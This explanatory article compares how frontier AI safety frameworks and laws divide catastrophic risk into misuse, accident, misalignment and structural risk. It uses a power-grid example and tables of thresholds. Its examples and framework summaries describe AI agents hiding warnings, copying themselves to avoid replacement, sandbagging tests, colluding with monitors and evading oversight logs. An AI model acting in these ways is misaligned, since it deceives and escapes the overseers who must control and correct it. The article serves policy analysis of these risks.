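# How frontier AI safety frameworks and laws divide misuse, accident and misalignment risk

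## What are misuse, accident and misalignment, and which documents have to sort them?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model sets out how it will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, 12 companies published or updated one during 2025. The European Union now enforces risk-management duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

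Anyone who writes a frontier AI safety framework or law has to divide catastrophic risk into kinds, because a test that works for one kind may be useless for another. They can divide it by cause, such as a malicious user, an honest error or a model with aims nobody wanted. They can also divide it by harm domain, meaning the kind of damage or weapon, such as biological or cyber, regardless of cause. Most documents mix the two approaches.

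### One power failure, four causes

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI model. An accident is harm that no person intends and no model pursues, such as harm from an error, a malfunction or an unforeseen interaction. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not want. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single culprit.

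Suppose a transmission line burns out on a hot evening and a region loses power. This could be a case of misuse, in which an extortionist used a model to find a flaw in the grid operator's control software and overloaded the line through it. The model did what its user asked.

Another version is an accident, with no attacker. The operator has put an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software with little supervision, in charge of routing power. The line is overdue for repair, but nobody has entered that in the records the agent can read, so the agent sends it a normal load.

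In a misalignment version of this example, the repair record is there. Training rewarded the agent for keeping emergency call-outs low, and the agent learned to keep the call-out figure low whatever the state of the equipment. It suppresses the warnings that would have brought an engineer, and the line fails.

In the structural version, the region's utilities have used AI forecasts over several years to justify thinner and thinner reserves, because any utility that kept a wide margin would have lost business to its neighbours. The reserves then fall short in a heatwave, without any attack, missing record or suppressed warning.

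The households in the dark cannot tell these cases apart, and an engineer who sees only the burnt line may not be able to either. But the remedies have little in common. The model's developer can screen users and block requests to guard against the extortionist. The remedy for the missing record is better data, or an independent check on each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. A better record would not fix the agent that hides warnings. Its developer has to correct the training and watch the agent itself until that works. If the region's reserves have run down, no single developer can restore them.

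### Where the terms come from

The power grid accident is an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from artificial general intelligence. The paper separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because each calls for a different kind of countermeasure. The four areas differ in which actor, if any, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes result from the complexity of the world, and structural risks from incentives and culture.

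The difficult distinction is between a mistake and misalignment, since in both cases a model does damage that nobody asked for. Shah and colleagues base it on what the system "knew", in a very broad sense. They call an output misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict because it lies in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings, and harm that results from it is a mistake. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke to a user who is at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral. By this test, the agent without the repair record made a mistake and the agent that hid the warnings was misaligned. Applying the test to a real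 outage may therefore require access to the model's internals and training history, which a grid operator is unlikely to have.

The DeepMind terms differ from the plain definitions above in a few ways. Shah and colleagues count harm as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, so their term would exclude a developer that deliberately used its own model to do harm. They define misalignment broadly enough to include statistical bias in loan decisions and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), neither of which requires anything like a plan. They also use time to separate mistakes, which are short runs of outputs, from structural risks, whose causes build up slowly enough that people could in principle counteract them. If the actions of two utilities' agents clashed and caused harm within seconds, that would therefore count as an accident, even though no single agent was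 at fault.

The paper treats its four areas as overlapping and possibly incomplete. It develops countermeasures only for misuse and misalignment, and leaves mistakes aside because it considers them much less likely to cause severe harm.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, instead uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use corresponds closely to misuse. Malfunctions cover both "reliability challenges", such as invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice, and "loss of control", so accident and misalignment share one category. The report also separates these two differently from DeepMind. Shah and colleagues classify misleading advice that comes from sycophancy as misalignment, but in the report it would fit most naturally under reliability challenges.

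The same taxonomy also mixes the two ways of sorting. Its top level sorts risks by cause, but the next level divides malicious use largely by harm domain: criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are not divided this way, so a biological disaster that began as an honest error has no heading of its own. This matters little in a scientific review, but if a rulebook assigned tests by heading, it could mean that nobody tests for such a disaster.

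"Systemic risk" has two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the economy, such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy, a meaning close to structural risk. The EU's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever the cause.

The choice of terms matters in practice because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making models do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient model also serves a malicious user better. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

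### The grid, its gaps and its duplications

Causes and harm domains are independent, so they form a grid. In the column headings below, "loss of control" means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

| Cause | Biological or chemical harm | Damage to power grids and other infrastructure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A novice follows a model's laboratory instructions to make a pathogen | An extortionist uses a model to break into a grid's control software | A user strips out a model's safeguards and sets it loose to copy itself |
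| Accident | A research agent designs a dangerous organism and nobody recognises the danger | An agent overloads a line because nobody recorded that it needed repair | A faulty backup system keeps restarting an agent that its operators have switched off |
| Misalignment | A laboratory agent conceals a containment fault so that its experiment can go on | An agent suppresses warnings to keep its call-out figures low | A model copies itself to an outside server to avoid replacement |
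| Structural risk | Rival laboratories trim their biosafety checks, each to keep pace with the others | Utilities whittle down their reserves year by year | Institutions hand over decision after decision until nobody can take them back |

Loss of control and misalignment are different things, though people often treat them as one. In the grid, the faulty backup system causes a loss of control without any misaligned model. The agent that suppresses warnings is misaligned, but its operator can still switch it off.

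A gap is a route to catastrophic harm for which a document requires no assessment or no safeguard (any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm). On the grid, a gap appears as an empty cell, or as a cell that contains a test but no required response if the model fails it. Wording alone can create a gap. A column headed "cyberattack" covers the extortionist but not the overloaded line, because an attack needs an attacker. Not every empty cell is a fault in the document, since some combinations are too unlikely, or too small in their effects, to belong in a text about catastrophe. Evidence is needed to decide whether a given omission is justified for that reason.

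A duplication occurs when two requirements fall on the same cell and make a company prove the same thing twice, under different categories or in different documents, with no gain in safety. Suppose a company has tested whether its model can break into industrial control systems and has reported the result under misuse. If it must argue the same result again under a loss-of-control category, that is duplication. If it must instead show whether the model would attempt such a break-in unprompted, it needs new evidence, because the first test measured only ability and not propensity (what a model tends to do). Using one safeguard for several cells is not duplication either, since it saves work.

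### Which documents do the sorting

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training, as Shah and colleagues point out. The documents therefore treat theft of the weights as a danger in itself.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires further assessment or safeguards. To set one for misuse, a developer first works out how someone could do severe harm with a model, and then how capable the model would have to be to help that person significantly more than existing tools do. The developer then devises test tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and sets a score that corresponds to the threshold. It can cite a model's result as grounds for saying that heavier safeguards are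 unnecessary only while the model stays below that score.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often well before customers have access. Outside users cannot misuse the model at that stage unless they steal it, but misalignment or an error can already cause damage. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it applied.

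| Document | Binds whom | Legal force | Since when | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | The company that writes it | Voluntary in origin | 2023 onwards | None in common; each company decides |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers that sign it | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act, which is binding | Code published July 2025; duties under the Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations |
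| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties for large ones | Binding statute with civil penalties | January 2026 | More than 10^26 training operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million |

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts adherence to it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and prove compliance by other means.

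Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The size test is less settled than the table suggests. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urge the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest it.

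SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which may be part of a system card, with each new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so it covers internal use in separate provisions.

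California lets each developer define its own capability thresholds and then holds it to what it wrote, which changes the standing of the companies' own documents. A company can use its existing developer framework to comply, or keep that framework separate and write a compliance framework, a document that shows how it meets a law or code. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying arrangement, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. California may go further. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches.

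SB 53's training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but is outside SB 53. Above 10^26 operations, both apply, and a developer that has enough revenue, has signed the Code and has its own framework must sort the same risks into three sets of categories.

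## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sort the risks in their own frameworks?

Google DeepMind divides risks first by cause and then by type of harm. OpenAI starts from what a model can do and considers cause only when choosing safeguards. Anthropic lists four situations, most of which combine an ability with the people or the model that could use it to do harm. All three include biological weapons and automated AI research. They differ over cyberattacks and manipulation, and most of all over where misalignment belongs.

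The frameworks in force are version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since 8 July 2026). In the table, CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | Misuse; AI research and misalignment | Three tracked capabilities; five research categories | Four "capability or usage" thresholds |
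| Harm that counts | "Severe", without a number | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, without a number |
| Biological and chemical | Two levels, covering all of CBRN | Two thresholds; nuclear and radiological are a research category | Two thresholds |
| Cyber | One level | Two thresholds | None |
| Manipulation | One exploratory level | None | None |
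| Misalignment | One level, in the lower tier | Research categories, and a factor in choosing safeguards | One threshold |
| Automated AI research | Two levels | Two thresholds | One threshold |

### Google DeepMind: misuse apart from misalignment

Google's main thresholds are called "critical capability levels". To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

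Google defines misuse as threat actors using the critical capabilities of a released or stolen model to cause harm. It sets one critical level in each of three misuse domains. A model reaches the CBRN level if, in Google's reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The cyber level has the same form but covers high-impact cyberattacks. The manipulation level, which Google labels exploratory, covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a level even if a rival's model already gives the same help. Google considers rival models later, when it decides how much protection is enough.

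These domains are part of Google's misuse category, so they cover only harm involving a human wrongdoer. If a model launched a cyberattack on its own initiative, the attack would fall under misalignment, which Google does not divide by type of harm.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set tracked levels for CBRN and misalignment, but not for cyber or manipulation. For both tiers, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. For the upper tier, it must also make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level. Google does not define "significant" or "severe" numerically, so an outsider cannot tell which tier would cover an attack that killed 500 people.

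Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had separate parts for misalignment and for machine-learning research, meaning the use of models to develop better models. But Google described the misalignment part as "illustrative only". That part had no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable and no recommended security level. Google also left misalignment off its list of the domains where severe risks seemed most likely to arise.

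Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework contained two misalignment levels, both based on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reached Level 1 if it understood its surroundings and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached Level 2 if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google suggested using an automated monitor to read this reasoning at Level 1, and was still researching how to respond to Level 2.

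In April 2026 Google merged the misalignment part of its framework with the part on AI research. Level 1 became a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", with almost the same wording. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A coding agent would show situational awareness by working out which log files its supervisors read, and stealth by making a change that leaves no trace in those files.

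Since the merger, Google must periodically assess misalignment risk once a model reaches the tracked level, which it did not have to do before. The assessment has to cover high-risk internal deployments, in which staff use the model for work such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Google can accept the risk if either its safeguards suffice or the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make misalignment dangerous. The second condition has no equivalent for misuse, because the bad intention is the user's. For misuse, Google looks instead at how often people have attempted it.

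The merger also removed Level 2, so Version 3.1 has no threshold for a model that can defeat monitoring. Google's assessors may still notice the problem when they judge how well the safeguards work, but they don't have to check for it under any named level.

Misalignment by itself is now also in the lower tier. It enters the upper tier only through the two critical levels for AI research, where Google says misalignment, misuse and structural risks may all become severe. Even great skill at evading oversight would therefore not require a safety case if the model were mediocre at AI research. That combination may be unlikely, because planning and coding skills help with both, but it is still odd to grade a significant loss of human control as less than severe.

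### OpenAI: capabilities first, causes later

OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before release. At Critical, the model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

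A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would give. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

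Some of these thresholds assume a human user and others do not. OpenAI intends them to cover both what a system might help someone do and what it might do on its own. A model that can break into hardened systems without human help therefore crosses the Critical threshold, whether a criminal or the model itself is more likely to start the attack.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

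- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario reaches the scale of deaths or damage in the definition.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available around 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

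Persuasion, a category in the first version, failed these criteria. OpenAI argues that many of its dangers need a response from society as a whole, and says it now handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of influence campaigns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because a developer is still responsible even when society also needs to respond. OpenAI does not specify which criterion persuasion fails, but the fifth is the most likely, since influence usually builds up slowly enough for people to counteract it. Google made a similar point about the slower pace of harm from manipulation, but kept the category and treated the pace as a reason for lighter security. OpenAI does include manipulation in a separate compliance framework, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

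OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological risk from its tracked categories, because much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is secret and the company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The risk became one of five research categories, which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The other four relate to misalignment.

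| Research category | What it covers | OpenAI's possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked capability |
| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real conditions, which makes the tests invalid | Find a test method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper limit on ability |
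| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gaining resources, with severe harm as the result | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or planting weaknesses in safeguard code | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any tracked capability |

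OpenAI says it treats such categories differently because some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers. Autonomy is an example of the first reason. Version 2 split version 1's single "model autonomy" category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked capability because it could describe a distinct danger, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. It didn't track the other two because it judged its accounts of how they would lead to severe harm too immature.

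Sandbagging and undermining safeguards fit the second reason. They are also hard to measure, which makes them hard to fit into a system of thresholds based on test scores. OpenAI defines both as an ability together with a propensity, but its measurability criterion requires tests of capability. A propensity can vary with the setting, and sandbagging distorts the results of the tests meant to detect it.

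Cause enters when OpenAI selects safeguards. It considers two main ways in which a capability could lead to severe harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model, and looks for separate protections against each. The thresholds do not all require both kinds:

- High biological and chemical capability requires security controls and safeguards against misuse.
- High cybersecurity capability requires both of these, and also safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.
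- High self-improvement capability requires only security controls.

OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently because a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or disable its monitors. OpenAI could then be unable to track the other risks. For biology, the omission is defensible at the High level, where the threshold concerns advice that a human must act on.

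The omission is harder to defend for self-improvement. Having a model at the High level is like giving every OpenAI researcher a research engineer, so the model may help build its successor and the tests for that successor. Misalignment could do lasting damage there, yet the entry for the threshold contains no safeguards against it. The research category for long-range autonomy partly fills the gap by providing for a misalignment report whenever a model is High in any tracked capability, but OpenAI lists that report only as a "potential response".

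AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reviews version 2 of the framework. It welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal deployment but calls the framework "totally inadequate" on misalignment. One complaint is that OpenAI mostly does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It had rated none of its earlier models above High. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

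Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that goes beyond the current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would develop the framework to connect safeguards across training and deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the existing framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds that the company had once considered only hypothetically.

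On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to publish an update before any model reached that level, and had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It stopped only part of the work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and let Astra workloads resume once they met new security controls. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on whether those controls meet a Critical standard, a question the 2025 framework leaves open.

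No successor appears to have come out by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in preparation, that would require the company to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, gives the clearest sign of how the company may sort risk in future. It arranges safeguards by stage. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour during internal deployment, and guards against both misuse and misalignment at external deployment.

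If the new framework follows that order, it will consider a model's stage in its life cycle before its capability. This would suit misalignment, which can cause harm before any customer has access to the model. Some safeguards would also no longer depend on a model crossing a capability threshold.

### Anthropic: four situations

Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds: two for different kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research in key domains. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful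 would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in this policy, giving existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. It leaves statutory definitions to its separate compliance frameworks. This wording seems to set a higher bar than OpenAI's, since a disaster that killed several thousand people would not necessarily destabilise global systems.

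A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and well-trained recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Both thresholds therefore concern misuse. Neither mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, although in March 2025 Anthropic was still adding a threshold for CBRN as a whole.

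The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. A system crosses the threshold once it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For the near term, Anthropic has in mind AI companies themselves, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

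Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. The same model could be over the threshold inside an AI company, where it writes security code and runs experiments, and under it at a firm that uses it to draft letters. Google's stealth level depends only on what the model can do, and Google considers internal use later, in the risk assessment. Anthropic's wording also covers only risks of global catastrophe. The power-grid agent that hides warnings is misaligned, but it falls outside that wording because a regional blackout does not raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

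Anthropic used to tie misalignment to AI research in its policy. The first version, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication. The 2024 version reduced this to a checkpoint for further evaluation and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. Once a model crossed the lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but reported that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3.0, a complete rewrite of the policy. Under the present policy, Anthropic can examine sabotage without first deciding whether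 AI has automated research.

Google grouped misalignment with AI research in the same spring that Anthropic separated them. The two approaches are closer than their headings suggest, because both companies now start to examine misalignment before a model can automate research. They differ on severity, as Anthropic ties its misalignment threshold directly to global catastrophe, while Google places its own in the tier for lesser harm.

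Anthropic sets no separate threshold for cybersecurity in its policy and gives no specific reason there. It does say that it wants to limit the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and that other documents cover other concerns. Google and OpenAI both consider severe harm from cyberattacks plausible enough for a threshold, though one could argue that few cyberattacks would be catastrophic in Anthropic's demanding sense. At OpenAI, cybersecurity was the first capability to reach Critical. Axios also reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations.

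Anthropic can still assess cyber risk despite this omission. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers at least the dangers behind the four thresholds, and it may add others. The misalignment threshold would also cover a model that used hacking skills to sabotage its developer. But the policy specifies no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic would have to consider the risk of a criminal using the model.

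### Why automated AI research fits no single cause

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all set a threshold for a model's ability to speed up AI research, even though a model can do this without harming anyone, having a malicious user or having unwanted aims. If AI advances faster than developers can test models and build safeguards, the other risks become harder to manage.

Suppose a company's research agents produce in two months the progress that used to take a year. The next model might be able to help a novice make a pathogen before the company has a filter for such requests, increasing the risk of misuse. The agents might pass on an unwanted aim to the model they are training, and too few people might be checking the work to notice. Rival companies, afraid of falling behind, might shorten their own tests, which is a structural risk.

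Anthropic explains that at this threshold, AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats it lists, and more, develop very quickly. It therefore recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument about three possible sources of catastrophe: outside users, including those backed by powerful states; the company's own employees and other insiders; and the models.

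Google's reasoning is similar. In version 3.0, Google listed three concerns about models that can accelerate AI research. The ability may indicate that a model can better undermine human control. It may tempt companies to deploy models more widely and in riskier ways. And outsiders who misused such a model could obtain or spread other powerful models. Version 3.1 describes AI research as a cross-cutting risk factor that could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural risks. The heading "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" is therefore somewhat misleading, because machine learning R&D can also lead to misuse, which Google treats elsewhere.

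OpenAI is mainly concerned about oversight. At its Critical threshold, new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system, could emerge faster than OpenAI's current practices can identify and reduce them. This wording does not depend on any one cause either.

The companies are less close on how to tell when AI research has reached the dangerous point.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
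|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model has made AI progress accelerate substantially from historical rates | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
| OpenAI | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
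| Anthropic | None | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to rise further |

Some of these tests measure a model's abilities, and others measure its effect on the pace of progress. A company can, at least in principle, test whether a model could replace a research team before anyone relies on it. But it can confirm that progress has accelerated only after the acceleration has begun, which is why OpenAI calls its own measure of pace a lagging indicator. Google relies partly on records of its own progress for these levels because, unlike with misuse, it does not expect outsiders to work harder at AI research than it does.

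Anthropic has clarified or revised its definition twice since February 2026. It now defines a doubled rate as making as much progress in one year as in two years at the old pace. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a company that achieved an 81-fold gain in one year would have doubled its rate. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate, because twice the input may not yield twice the progress.

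In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic considered a case where progress from other sources slows by half and AI tools make up exactly the difference, so overall progress stays steady. It decided that this would not count as a dramatic acceleration, because the trend might well continue as it was. The case would not meet Google's lower threshold either, because that threshold compares progress with historical rates. It could meet OpenAI's High threshold, which is based on how much the model helps each researcher.

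Anthropic's choice makes sense for the danger it wants to detect here, the start of runaway self-improvement. But the company in this example would depend on AI for half its progress, and the opportunities for sabotage would be as great as if progress had sped up. Under Anthropic's policy, the misalignment threshold would have to cover the risk of sabotage. It can, because it depends on how much people rely on a model and what the model has access to, regardless of the pace of research.

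Four other large developers covered misalignment to different degrees in their 2025 frameworks. Meta's framework of February 2025, which partly informed OpenAI's five criteria, dealt only with cybersecurity and with chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's, from the same month, added automated AI research, and Microsoft's added advanced autonomy. Both additions concern abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous, but neither company set a threshold for misaligned behaviour itself. xAI's framework of August 2025 came closer to doing so. It covered loss of control alongside malicious use and limited how often a model could lie in a test of its honesty. California's law has since given large developers a reason to revise their frameworks, so later versions may cover more.

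## How does the EU Code of Practice sort the risks?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each chose their own risk categories, but a company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code accepts categories chosen by independent experts. The chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sorts risks mainly by the harm that results. Every provider must assess four risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and search a much broader list for others. Causes such as misuse and misalignment appear mostly in a separate list of "sources", and one risk can have several sources.

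### What makes a risk "systemic"

The chapter uses the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
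- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

The cause does not matter, so an honest error that blacked out a region could qualify as a systemic risk, just as an attack could. A provider can use the word "specific" to argue that a risk is not systemic if a much weaker model could cause the same harm just as easily.

### A broad search and four fixed risks

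A provider identifies risks in two ways. The first is to list the risks that could stem from its model, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples that providers must draw on, beginning with "risks of major accidents". Others are risks to critical infrastructure, mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power or illegal content. The provider must also consider incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

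The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list and decides which ones are systemic. The Code treats the three parts of the legal definition as essential and six other features as contributing factors: the risk may grow with capability, grow with the model's reach, develop faster than people can respond, set off further risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people or events do disproportionate harm. The Code does not require a risk to be fast or irreversible, whereas OpenAI tracks a capability only if its harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

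The Code treats four specified risks, including cyber offence, as identified for every model, whatever the provider finds in its own search. A provider must therefore analyse cyber offence and set a threshold for it, even if it expects the risk to be low. It must also consider major accidents, but it can drop them if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of one.

### Which causes the four specified risks cover

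| Specified risk | Core of the definition | Misuse | Accident | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear "attacks or accidents" | Named | Named | Not named |
| Loss of control | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not named, but can fit | Not named, but can fit | Named |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Named | Does not fit | Not named, but can fit |
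| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Fits | Hard to fit | Not named, but can fit |

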